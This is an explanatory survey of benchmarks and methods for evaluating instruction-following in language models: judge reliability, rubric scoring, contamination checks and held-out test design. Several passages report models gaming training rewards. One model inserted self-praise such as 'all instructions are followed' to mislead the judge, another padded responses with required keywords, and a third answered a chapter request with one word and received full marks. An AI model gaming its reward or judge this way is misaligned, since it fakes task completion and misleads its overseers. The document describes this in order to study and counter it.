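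Lyu and colleagues then used the best method for each category: similarity for open questions and fact checking, the judge alone for brainstorming and summarising, and the judge with the human answer for the other seven. This combination agreed with people 69.4% of the time. People agreed with each other 67.0% of the time, and random choices agreed with people 48.2% of the time.

People disagree a lot about open-ended responses, so a method that tracks the typical preference can match the majority more often than one individual does without being a better judge. The 69.4% is also probably a little high, because the researchers chose the methods using the same pairs. In seven of the 11 categories, the chosen method led the next best by less than three points. With about 160 pairs per category, leads that small could easily be chance.

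The open questions show a more serious problem. Always picking the shorter response matched people's choices 61.6% of the time, more often than the chosen method did. On the finished benchmark, where a model's score is its win rate against Llama 3.1 405B, GPT4All 13B scored 90.2% on open questions and Llama 3.1 70B scored 84.3%, although GPT4All was one of the weakest models overall, at 9.9%. Tülu 3 70B's score on open questions fell from 95.1% after SFT to 56.9% after DPO, while its brainstorming score rose from 2.8% to 51.3%. The most likely explanation is that the similarity method gives short answers higher scores because the human answers are short. A developer who trusted these scores would conclude that DPO had badly damaged the model's ability to answer questions.

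### Judges' preference for length and style

Model judges tend to have the opposite bias, favouring longer answers. AlpacaEval 2 adjusts its win rates for this. Lyu and colleagues instead measured the bias directly, as the share of pairs in which a judge preferred the longer response minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest bias of the four judges, and showing it the human answer reduced the difference to 1.4 points. The human raters slightly preferred shorter responses, so a preference for longer ones would have been an error on these pairs.

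Judges also favor model-written prose. When Lyu and colleagues had them compare a model's response with the human-written answer, all the judges strongly preferred the model's. A human answer therefore seems to work better as a reference for the judge than as one of the candidates.

The judge's instructions also affect how often it agrees with human annotators. In one comparison, Llama reached 68.4% agreement when given the annotators' own guidelines and examples, against 66.3% with AlpacaEval's prompt. Some apparently poor judgments may therefore reflect different criteria from those the annotators used.

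### How well judges detect violations

HREF tests whether a judge picks the response that people prefer. Scoring with a rubric requires a different skill, because the judge has to decide whether a response meets each item. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this skill with 842 instructions and 6,011 responses from 16 models. Annotators had marked whether each response met each constraint, except where a program could check it.

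The most informative measure is the F1 score on violated constraints. It combines precision (the share of reported violations that are real) and recall (the share of real violations that the judge reports) using the same formula as ROUGE-L, and ranges from 0 to 1. Wen and colleagues also had the judges rank responses to the same instruction. One response counted as better than another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. The last column gives the correlation between each judge's ranking and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal.

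| Judge | F1, constraints met | F1, constraints violated | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.880 | 0.531 | 0.422 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.845 | 0.335 | 0.238 |

The first column is nearly useless because every judge looks competent in it. The responses met 74.6% of the constraints, so a judge that approved everything would score about 0.85 in that column and zero on violations. Llama 3.3 70B does little better than that. Even the best of the 22 judges was worse than people at finding violations, and people were far from perfect. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

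Checking constraints one at a time worked better than asking which response was better overall. GPT-5 mini's ranking correlation was 0.519 with the first method and 0.456 with the second, and GLM-4.6's was 0.422 and 0.270. Specialised reward models, which developers train to score responses, scored no higher than 0.133. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024), which introduced the ComplexBench test, also found that separate yes-or-no questions agreed with human judgments much better than a single score for the whole response.

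Judges had the most trouble with constraints on style and on the situation, such as writing for a particular social setting. They also did worse when the instruction had more constraints and when a stronger model had written the response, so a judge may become inadequate as the models it scores improve. Some simple measures help. GLM-4.6's correlation rose to 0.484 when Wen and colleagues took a majority vote over five judgments, and fell to 0.284 when they turned its reasoning off.

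### Rubrics written by experts

A judge can only check what is on the list. For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Meta benchmark of 1,645 conversations, experts wrote both the prompts and the rubrics. The benchmark covers single requests with at least six instructions, instructions that carry over from earlier in a conversation, and instructions in a system prompt (text that a developer places before the user's messages). The experts kept only prompts on which a model had failed.

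In one AdvancedIF example, a user asks for a list of hikes in the Ozarks. The rubric has seven items, including five to eight hikes, order by walking time, and headers in bold, italics and underlining. A response that misses only the header format still fails, because the benchmark requires every item. When AdvancedIF came out, GPT-5 had the highest average, 77.9%. It passed 86.9% of the single requests but only about 73% of the other two kinds.

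Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, use much longer rubrics. Their public benchmark has 75 prompts and 1,559 criteria, or about 21 per prompt, for work such as scheduling and business writing. They describe how to write criteria that a judge can apply:

1. Read several models' responses and restate what the user wants and why. If a user who has fluently summarised an economics article in Spanish asks for help with the language, a list of beginners' vocabulary shouldn't earn points.
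2. Break the goal into the smallest criteria that still mean something on their own.
3. Grade a response by hand and check that the judge agrees. If it doesn't, look for ambiguity in the criterion.
4. Edit the response so that the correct verdict changes, and check that the judge's verdict changes too.

Step 3 showed that a judge had wrongly failed a poem for alliteration because it contained "his heart". The author fixed the criterion by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds.

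Gemini 3.1 Pro led the June 2026 leaderboard, passing 40.4% of prompts outright. All-or-nothing scoring magnifies the differences between models. GPT-5.5 passed 38.7% of prompts and its predecessor GPT-5.4 only 4.9%, but if a model's failures were independent and every prompt had 21 criteria, those scores would correspond to meeting about 96% and 87% of the criteria. The order of the top seven models is also uncertain, because they all scored between 33% and 41% and there were only 75 prompts.

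All-or-nothing scoring also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that a response meets, a perfect response would pass a seven-item rubric 70% of the time and a 21-item rubric only 34% of the time. Reporting the share of criteria met alongside the pass rate makes this effect easier to spot.

#### Rubrics as training rewards

Developers also use rubrics as rewards in training, where a model can exploit the judge's weaknesses. When He, Li and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick this way, some responses included statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge into giving higher scores. They fine-tuned a judge on human verdicts, raising its F1 agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. They also added two items to every rubric, requiring that the response contain no such self-praise and that it not break off before the end. With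 these changes, training raised the model's AdvancedIF score from 51.4% to 58.1%.

Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts, using the share of criteria met as the reward. That share rose from 57.9% to 73.4% on held-out prompts. The model also improved from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests longer conversations, although it had trained only on single requests. The MultiChallenge gain is the better evidence of transfer because Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which also supplied AdvancedIF's prompts and rubrics. They nevertheless describe AdvancedIF as independent of their data. The results come from one training run.

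### When the score leaves out the task

If training rewards only meeting the constraints, a model can earn the reward without doing the task. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu on constraints, its IFEval score rose but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell by more than a third. For example, one training prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit. The response had to have at least 972 words, highlight at least six sections, use "interview" at least five times, and include "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder". The model repeated those five words in bold over and over, and never mentioned flowers or prices.

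Pyatkin and colleagues also removed the constraints from the IFEval and IFBench prompts and had GPT-4.1 rate how well the responses answered what remained. The responses from before the training got higher ratings. This alone doesn't prove that the model got worse, since some constraints are bound to spoil an answer, such as requiring each word of a one-sentence summary to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The lower AlpacaEval score is harder to explain this way, because AlpacaEval doesn't add such constraints to its prompts.

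#### A combined reward

Their proposed remedy uses a reward model to score the overall quality of each response. If *V* is the reward for meeting constraints and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward *F* is:

F = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V, if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
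| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Constraint reward only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Combined reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward avoided 84% of the loss on AlpacaEval but sacrificed 55% of the gain on IFEval and 76% on IFBench. That is a lot to give up for a developer who cares about unseen constraints. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because the combined run also used different training settings, including half as many responses per prompt.

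The formula also favors meeting constraints over answering well. Suppose a prompt has one constraint, worth one point. A string of keywords that meets it earns 0.5, while an excellent answer that misses it earns nothing. The reward model can increase the reward for a good answer only if that answer meets the constraint.

### LIFT-Bench: scoring both together

*LIFT*, published by AI21 Labs in October 2026, includes the task itself in the checklist. Each of LIFT-Bench's 784 tasks asks for a document on a given topic, and most supply an outline. Constraints apply to individual sections. In a document about the ice hockey world championships, for example, the section on history must explain the tournament's origins and its importance to the sport, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. A program checks the language and counts the uses of "tournament", and a model judge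 checks the content.

For tasks with an outline, the score is:

score = 0.1 × (share of outline constraints met) + 0.9 × (share of all other constraints met)

The paper seems to go too far in claiming that a response with the right formatting but no meaningful document would score close to zero. The 90% share also covers program-checked constraints such as language and keyword counts, and the benchmark draws about as many of these as of the judged ones. In the ice hockey example, a few lines of German nonsense that repeated "tournament" would meet two of the section's four constraints. Such a response could get full marks on IFBench, but not on this benchmark.

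Limiting a constraint to one section also makes judging easier, because the judge can read that section alone. LIFT compared its judge, Gemma 4 31B, with human labels on 305 responses, 78 of which broke the constraint. The judge caught 10 of these violations when it saw the full request and the whole document, and 33 when it saw only the relevant part. It still missed more than half of the violations, so LIFT-Bench's content scores are probably too high.

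Strong models score higher on tasks with outlines than on tasks without them, even though the tasks with outlines have far more constraints. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 with outlines and 0.71 without, and Kimi K3 averaged 0.95 and 0.84. In tasks without an outline, each constraint applies to the whole document. Some of these tasks may have constraints that can't all be satisfied, because the program that generates the tasks doesn't check for conflicts.

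#### LIFT-Train against IFTrain

LIFT-Train is a set of training tasks built in the same way, with the benchmark's score as the reward. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on it and, separately, on IFTrain, whose reward depends only on constraints. These are the scores, in per cent, after 180 training steps:

| Test | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
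| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Each training set mainly improved scores on the tests that resemble it. On AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which resemble neither training set, IFTrain lowered scores slightly and LIFT-Train raised them slightly. No difference on these two tests exceeds three points, so the table is weak evidence that LIFT-Train makes a model better at following instructions in general.

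During training on IFTrain, the median response to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and still scored at least 0.8 out of 1. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The model wrote only "China" and received full marks. During training on LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no response under 30 words scored 0.8 or higher.

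Some of this contrast comes from the prompts, since LIFT-Train always asks for a document and IFTrain often asks questions that need only a short answer. The researchers therefore trained another model on the LIFT tasks without outlines, which look more like IFTrain's prompts. Its responses did not collapse either, but the topics still differed from IFTrain's. A stricter test would train two models on identical prompts but include the content criteria in only one model's reward.

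## Keeping final tests out of development

LIFT-Train and IFTrain each raised scores mainly on the tests that resembled them. A developer who used IFBench to choose between the two would pick IFTrain, and the finished model's IFBench score would be a poor measure of how well it follows other instructions. This can happen whenever developers look at a test while deciding what to train on, even if no test items leak into the training data.

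Part of the effect is luck, because developers train many versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, which favours versions that happened to do well on that test. Lambert and colleagues ran the SFT stage of their 70-billion-parameter Tülu model with three random seeds, which averaged 71.8, 70.0 and 72.6 on the development tests, and kept the third. Scores also vary when the same test is repeated on the same model. Ettinger and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.88 points between runs of IFEval. If the scores of 20 equally good versions varied by that much, the highest score would on average be about 1.6 points too high.

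Specialisation can have a much larger effect. For example, developers who train a model on IFEval's constraint types can make it better at those without necessarily improving it on others.

### Two tests for each skill

Lambert and colleagues prepared for both problems by dividing Tülu 3's tests into a development set, which they consulted throughout, and a held-out set, whose scores they did not examine while developing the models. These are the main pairs:

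| Skill | Development test | Held-out test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | MMLU: exam questions | GPQA: very hard science questions written by experts |
| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard: difficult tasks | AGIEval: questions from exams such as the SAT and LSAT |
| Mathematics | MATH: competition problems | DeepMind Mathematics: 56 categories of problem |
| Coding | HumanEval: short Python functions | BigCodeBench-Hard: 148 harder problems |
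| Following instructions | IFEval: 25 constraint types | IFEval-OOD: 52 other constraint types |

An evaluator can use pairs like these to detect overfitting. If training raises a model's score on MATH but not on DeepMind Mathematics, the model has probably learned patterns specific to MATH rather than become better at mathematics in general. The team had six development tests for safety but no held-out one, so it could not make this check there.

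The researchers also designed the prompts and scoring of the two sets independently. The development tests mostly follow existing practice, which often means showing the model several solved examples as earlier turns of a conversation. The held-out tests give plain instructions, as a user would, and accept answers that depart slightly from the requested format. The researchers refined the held-out prompts and scoring on older models, so they could not adjust them to suit Tülu 3. They could, however, adjust the development tests while working on Tülu 3. When they noticed that models often broke MATH's answer format, they wrote a more forgiving scorer that sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points. The correction was sensible, but it also fitted the test to the models under development.

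IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution") uses only constraint types missing from IFEval, such as naming at least N different people or putting a keyword in the Nth sentence. The team built it in much the same way as IFBench, which some of the same researchers released in 2025.

### Training data that helped on only one test

To improve Tülu's handling of constraints, the team generated 29,980 training prompts with "personas", or short descriptions of imaginary people. They gave GPT-4o a persona and an example of one of IFEval's 25 constraint types, and asked for a new instruction. They made persona-based mathematics and coding problems in a similar way. After settling on the SFT data, they retrained the 8-billion-parameter model without parts of it:

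| Left out of SFT | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72.8 | 17.6 | 31.5 | 32.3 |
| All persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 31.8 |
| All mathematics data | 70.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 23.3 |
| WildChat conversations | 70.1 | 20.8 | 31.8 | 31.2 |

Removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19.2 points and raised the IFEval-OOD score by 0.4. Most of the IFEval drop probably comes from losing the constraint prompts, even though they made up only 3% of the SFT prompts, because removing the mathematics data lowered the score by just 2.2 points. IFEval-OOD was easy enough to show progress, since later training stages raised the same model's score from 17.6 to 24.3. The persona data therefore seems to have improved the model on IFEval's constraint types but not on new ones.

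Leaving out the mathematics data, by contrast, lowered the MATH score by 8.0 points and the DeepMind Mathematics score by 9.0, so what the model learned from it did carry over. The team could not have told these two cases apart with development tests alone.

Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their choices overfitted to IFEval. They had no strong reason to drop the persona data, since it did no measurable harm on new constraint types and people ask for word limits and bullet points. But the 19 points are not evidence that the model got better at following instructions in general.

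### Whether the whole pipeline generalised

The *Tülu 3* paper concludes that the pipeline "generalizes well to unseen evaluations". The table shows how scores changed between the SFT stage and the final model, after DPO and RLVR:

| Skill | 8B, development | 8B, held-out | 70B, development | 70B, held-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | 65.9 → 68.2 | 31.9 → 35.7 | 78.9 → 83.1 | 43.3 → 48.0 |
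| Reasoning | 67.9 → 66.0 | 56.2 → 59.3 | 82.7 → 82.0 | 73.2 → 75.0 |
| Mathematics | 31.5 → 43.7 | 32.3 → 35.4 | 53.7 → 63.0 | 49.7 → 49.8 |
| Coding | 86.2 → 83.9 | 11.5 → 7.4 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 12.2 → 21.6 |
| Following instructions | 72.8 → 82.4 | 17.6 → 24.3 | 82.1 → 83.2 | 26.8 → 27.8 |
| **Average** | 64.9 → 68.8 | 29.9 → 32.4 | 78.1 → 80.7 | 41.0 → 44.4 |

The averages support the claim. The 8B model gained 3.9 points on the development tests and 2.5 on the held-out ones, and the 70B model gained 2.6 and 3.4. The individual skills are less consistent. According to the paper, the later stages still improved coding on the harder held-out test, but only the 70B model improved. The 8B model's score fell from 11.5 to 7.4, or from 17 solved problems to 11 out of 148, which could be chance. The 70B model's rise from 18 solved problems to 32 is less likely to be chance.

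The 70B model gained 9.3 points on MATH and only 0.1 on DeepMind Mathematics. Lambert and colleagues suspect that formatting explains most of the difference. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a system for typesetting formulas, while the DeepMind prompt asks for plain text, such as "x**2" for *x* squared. The trained models tended to use LaTeX in both, which often interfered with their reasoning, and the scoring program failed to recognise some of the answers. A better scorer would accept correct answers in the wrong format, but the models would still have failed to follow the format instruction because they had learned in training to use LaTeX.

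Llama 3.1 Instruct makes a useful comparison because Meta trained it from the same base models. These are average scores, leaving out safety because it has no held-out test:

| Model | 11 development tests | 7 held-out tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tülu 3 8B | 63.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 61.8 | 37.4 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 75.1 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 73.9 | 51.3 |

(The paper prints 36.4 for Llama's 8B held-out average, but the seven scores average 37.4.)

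Tülu is ahead of Llama on the tests its developers consulted but behind on the ones they held out. One would expect this if they had partly fitted the model to the development tests. But Lambert and colleagues say they don't know whether Meta used some of the held-out tests to develop Llama. If it did, those tests were held out only for Tülu, and some of Llama's lead could come from the same kind of fitting.

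### Checking for copied test items

Developers also need to keep the test items themselves out of the training data. Lambert and colleagues compared the prompts in each training dataset with the prompts in each test. For a test item *t* and a training example *s*:

overlap(t, s) = (tokens of *t* that fall inside a run of eight tokens also found in *s*) / (all tokens of *t*)

The team counted a test item as matched if its overlap with any one training example was above 0.5, and a dataset as contaminated if it matched more than 2% of the items in any test. They discarded every dataset that was contaminated with a held-out test. If a dataset was contaminated with a development test, they discarded it only if the model didn't need it, and otherwise deleted the matching examples. These deletions removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset.

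This check catches copies with small changes, such as a problem with different numbers, but it misses most paraphrases. For example, "Summarise this letter in two sentences without using any word twice" and "Give me the gist of this letter in two sentences, with no repeated words" share no run of eight words. The team tried comparing embeddings instead, but found it hard to tell paraphrases from texts that were only similar.

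In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's public training data for "semantic duplicates", which are training problems that would teach a model to solve a test problem even though they are worded differently. They compared embeddings to find the closest candidates for each test problem, then had a language model judge whether the candidates were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming competition site. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

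Those first two figures may include false matches. In a validation sample, the judge accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had marked as non-duplicates. With 100 candidates per test item, an error rate that high would give almost every item a false match. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, so the final error rate should be lower, but the accuracy of the headline figures depends on how much lower. MBPP is also likely to have real matches in any large collection of code, because it consists of standard exercises such as flattening a nested list.

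Their fine-tuning experiments are better evidence that duplicates matter. Training Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories, raised accuracy by about 20 points on that half and about as much on the other. When only four in 10,000 training examples were duplicates, the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimate for real data, accuracy on the other half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on similar text without duplicates made almost no difference. Scores on a related test of detective stories did not improve either, but Olmo 3 was near chance on that test, so it may have been too hard to show a gain.

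Published checks can also fail. Ettinger and colleagues report running the eight-token check on all of Olmo 3's post-training data. Spiesberger and colleagues nevertheless found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a logic puzzle test, in the data for one of the model's reinforcement learning stages. The Olmo team has since fixed the error.

Outsiders could find this mistake only because the data were public. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between training data and tests, and that nobody else can measure it without the data. Publishing the data does not prove that the developer used exactly those data. Repeating a training run on different hardware gives slightly different weights, so an outsider can't confirm that a model came from a given dataset. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) solve this for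 one small model in *OPEN-1B* by making every operation give identical results on different machines. Anyone can then rerun a single step of its pretraining and check that the result matches exactly.

A small training set is easier to check thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million pairs, using exact matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning. But even the most thorough search for copied items would have missed Tülu's persona data, because it repeats IFEval's constraint types rather than its prompts.

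### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this broader practice "training on the test task". It means using knowledge of the test's tasks to shape training, for example by adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data or choosing data that raises benchmark scores. They regard it as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but developers do it to different degrees, which makes comparisons between models misleading.

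They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and split them by whether training took place before or after November 2023. From about that date, developers' reports began to mention instruction data and similar material in pretraining. To compare the two groups fairly, they fitted this formula:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

*C* is the amount of computation used in pretraining, *c* is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, and *r* is the accuracy of guessing. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at the same amount of computation.

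| Models compared | θ on MMLU | θ on GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newer and older, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| Newer and older, after the same task practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without task practice | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same two groups, after further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The practice consisted of fine-tuning on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems. When every model received this practice, the newer models' advantage almost disappeared. The last two rows show a control experiment. The researchers gave the practice to only some of the older models, which created a gap much like the original one. They then trained both groups, and the gap disappeared.

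Memorised test items are an unlikely explanation. The newer models had no advantage on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, when the evaluator used likelihood scoring without listing the options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's format, with the options listed, the newer models scored higher, apparently because they had become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

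The proposed remedy is to give every model the same task practice before comparing them. Training compute predicted scores even more closely after this practice than before, which eases the concern that so much practice would make all models look alike. A more serious limitation is that the adjusted score measures how well a model does after practice, whereas most users use a model without training it further. Practice on the test's own tasks would also make it impossible to measure how well models follow unseen instructions.

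A modified version could avoid the second problem by training every model on the same constraint types, then testing them all on different ones. If one model still did better, extra practice its developers had given it on the familiar types would be a less likely explanation. This requires fine-tuning each model, which isn't possible with many commercial ones.

### How later open projects divide their tests

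*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on Olmo 3's predecessor, calls on all developers to state which tests they used for development and which they held out. The OLMo 2 team found that improvements on the development tests mostly carried over to the held-out ones.

For Olmo 3's base model, Ettinger and colleagues held out four tests, one for each broad ability they were targeting, and did not run them before release. The results for mathematics and coding are informative:

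| Base model | Mathematics, development | Mathematics, held-out | Coding, development | Coding, held-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olmo 3 7B | 54.7 | 23.7 | 30.7 | 17.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 41.7 | 16.2 | 10.4 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.9 | 24.1 | 21.2 | 9.1 |

Olmo 3 improved on OLMo 2 in all four columns, so its developers' choices did more than fit the development tests. It also keeps its coding lead over Llama in held-out testing. In mathematics, however, it leads Llama by 17.8 points on the development tests but trails by 0.4 on the held-out test, DeepMind Mathematics. Differences in other developers' training may also affect scores on that test. Gaperon 8B, another open model, scored 34.1 on it, well above Olmo 3, but only 16.9 on the development tests, possibly because it had trained on similar problems.

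None of the four held-out tests measures how well a model follows instructions. The team had held out BIG-Bench Hard for the base model, but during post-training they used both it and IFBench in the test suite for choosing between versions. About 30,000 of the 105,000 reinforcement learning prompts for the reasoning model combined up to five constraints from IFEval and IFTrain. Extending reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps raised the 32-billion-parameter model's IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Since few of IFBench's constraint types appear in IFTrain, the improvement probably includes some real transfer. But because the team used IFBench during development, the score can't show how well the model would do on another set of constraints.

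By 2026 automated systems were also using IFBench as a target. *Strategy Accumulation and Guided Execution for Automated LLM Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that plan and carry out a fine-tuning run, score the result and use what they learn to plan the next one. A Qwen2.5 model that started at 17.0% on IFBench averaged 24.4% after one round guided by experience from other tasks, and its best result from three rounds was 42.0%. The paper counts IFBench as an "unseen" task because the system had not previously searched for strategies on it. That makes it a fair test of whether the system can reuse experience, but a search that tries to maximise the IFBench score makes the test part of development. Such systems can also try far more versions than a human team, which makes it more likely that luck or specialisation will raise the score.

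### Private, fresh and generated tests

Evaluators can keep a test private so that developers can't train on its prompts deliberately or pick them up from the web. But if a model runs on its developer's servers, each evaluation sends the prompts there. Even with a private test, a developer who can submit 20 versions and see all 20 scores can keep the luckiest, so the evaluator has to limit submissions. Other researchers also can't inspect a private test for unfair or broken items.

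A test written after a model's training has ended rules out contamination without having to be kept secret. But each generation of models needs a new edition, and the evaluator has to rerun older models on it because it may be easier or harder than the last. New items alone are not enough. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of ZebraLogic, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 points on the other. Accuracy would probably also have risen on a new edition with the same kind of puzzle. Attaching IFEval's old constraint types to new requests would be the equivalent mistake.

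A program could keep generating new constraint types for as long as they are needed. It might choose a unit (words, sentences or sections), a property and a rule that relates them, then write both the instruction and the code that checks it. The evaluator could use each type only once. But types from one generator resemble each other, so a developer with the same generator can use it to produce training data. As with LIFT-Train, a model trained on that data may improve on the generator's own tests and hardly at all on others. An evaluator should therefore hold back some of the generator's units and rules as well as some of its output. People also need to check a sample, because a generator can easily produce constraints that contradict each other or make no sense with the request.

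For comparing a few models, the most practical choice is probably a few dozen private constraint types, written by people who haven't read the lists in IFEval, IFTrain or IFBench. The evaluator should run them only on finished models. If the results lead developers to change the training, those types become development tests, and the next model needs new ones.

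## Checking that the model uses the instruction

A private test with new constraint types can show that a model responds correctly to a type of request it wasn't trained on, but not how it arrived at the response. Suppose the prompt has a film review followed by "Is this review positive or negative?", and the model correctly answers "positive". It may have used the question, or it may have guessed the task from the input, because reviews in its training data usually came with a request for their sentiment. Or it may have learned only to reply with one of the options given, which is right half the time. In each case it would beat a base model that continues writing the review.

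Evaluators tell these explanations apart by changing or removing the instruction and keeping everything else the same, or by comparing the model with something that can't have used it:

| Control | What it suggests if the score is about as high |
| --- | --- |
| Guess at random among the permitted answers | The model may have learned only the form of the answer |
| Train on the same tasks without instructions | Practice on many tasks produced the gain |
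| Train with instructions cut down to the permitted answers | The description of the task added little |
| Test with an irrelevant instruction | The model can guess the task from the input |
| Test with an instruction for a different task | The model does the task it guesses, even when the user asks for another |
| Train on responses alone, or on one narrow task | The base model could already link requests to responses |

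Anyone can run the guessing and testing controls, but the others require training a model.

### Training without instructions

Wei and colleagues tested whether training FLAN on many tasks would have been enough without the instructions. They trained one version on bare inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." They trained another with only a label before each input, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]". They then tested both on four held-out clusters of tasks. They gave the version trained on bare inputs FLAN's normal instructions, because otherwise it couldn't have known which task to do. They tested the version trained on labels with instructions and, separately, with labels. Both versions did substantially worse than FLAN.

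Practice on many tasks therefore doesn't explain FLAN's results by itself. But the version trained on bare inputs had no instructions in its training data, so the unfamiliar format of the test may account for some of its low score. Testing with dataset-name labels avoids that problem, though the name of an unseen dataset gives a model less information than a sentence describing the task. FLAN's instructions for classification tasks also listed the permitted answers, so removing the whole instruction can't show whether FLAN relied on the task description or mainly on the list.

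### Descriptions, examples and guessing

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned a 770-million-parameter T5 model on 756 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions and tested it on the 119 held-out English tasks. For classification tasks, they cut each definition down to its permitted labels. For most other tasks, which require writing, they deleted the definition. A model trained and tested with these simplified definitions did almost as well as one that had the full definitions.

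They also trained models on solved examples with the right form but the wrong answers. With up to 50 training items per task, these models did almost as well as models trained on correct examples. With 200 items, the models trained on correct examples did slightly better.

To find out where the gains came from, Kung and Peng compared the tuned model with random guessing on the classification tasks:

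| System | Answers that are permitted labels | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T5, untuned | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5, tuned on one item per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random choice of a permitted label | 100% | 42.6% |
| T5, tuned on 200 items per task | – | 52% |

Tuning on one item per task more than tripled the score, but only to the level of guessing. The model had learned to answer with a label, and there is no sign that it had become better at choosing the right one. The result for 200 items is better than guessing, though by less than "52%" suggests. One can rescale the score so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1:

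(score − guessing) / (100 − guessing) = (52 − 42.6) / (100 − 42.6) = 0.16

A model can also score below its ability because its answers are in the wrong form. T0 got 34.0% of the classification items right, which is worse than guessing, because more than a third of its answers weren't permitted labels. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose a permitted label, its score rose to 51.3%. The same change raised a small Tk-Instruct model's score only from 44.3% to 47.1%. Some of T0's poor performance on Super-NaturalInstructions therefore came from the form of its answers.

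A weakness of the experiment with simplified definitions is that each prompt also contained two solved examples. Most people shown two letters with their summaries would know what to do with a third, even without the instruction "Summarise this letter". The result therefore shows that the definitions added little to the examples, not that the model ignored its instructions. The models did use the examples, since wrong examples in the test prompts lowered every model's score.

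Kung and Peng later repeated the experiment on two 7-billion-parameter models, putting one solved example in each prompt. One of them, Alpaca, is a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 general instructions.

| Model | Definitions | Classification | Writing (ROUGE-L) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA, untuned | Full | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| LLaMA, tuned on the collection | Full in training and test | 59.2% | 48.8 |
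| LLaMA, tuned on the collection | Simplified in training and test | 56.6% | 45.8 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning | Full in test | 45.1% | 44.4 |
| Alpaca, no further tuning | Simplified in test | 41.7% | 34.8 |

LLaMA made more than 90% of its gains without the full definitions. Alpaca lost 9.6 points on writing tasks when the definition was missing, so it had evidently been using the definition. These findings are compatible because a model can learn to manage without definitions if its training prompts never include them, while a model trained on ordinary requests comes to rely on what the request asks for.

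### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

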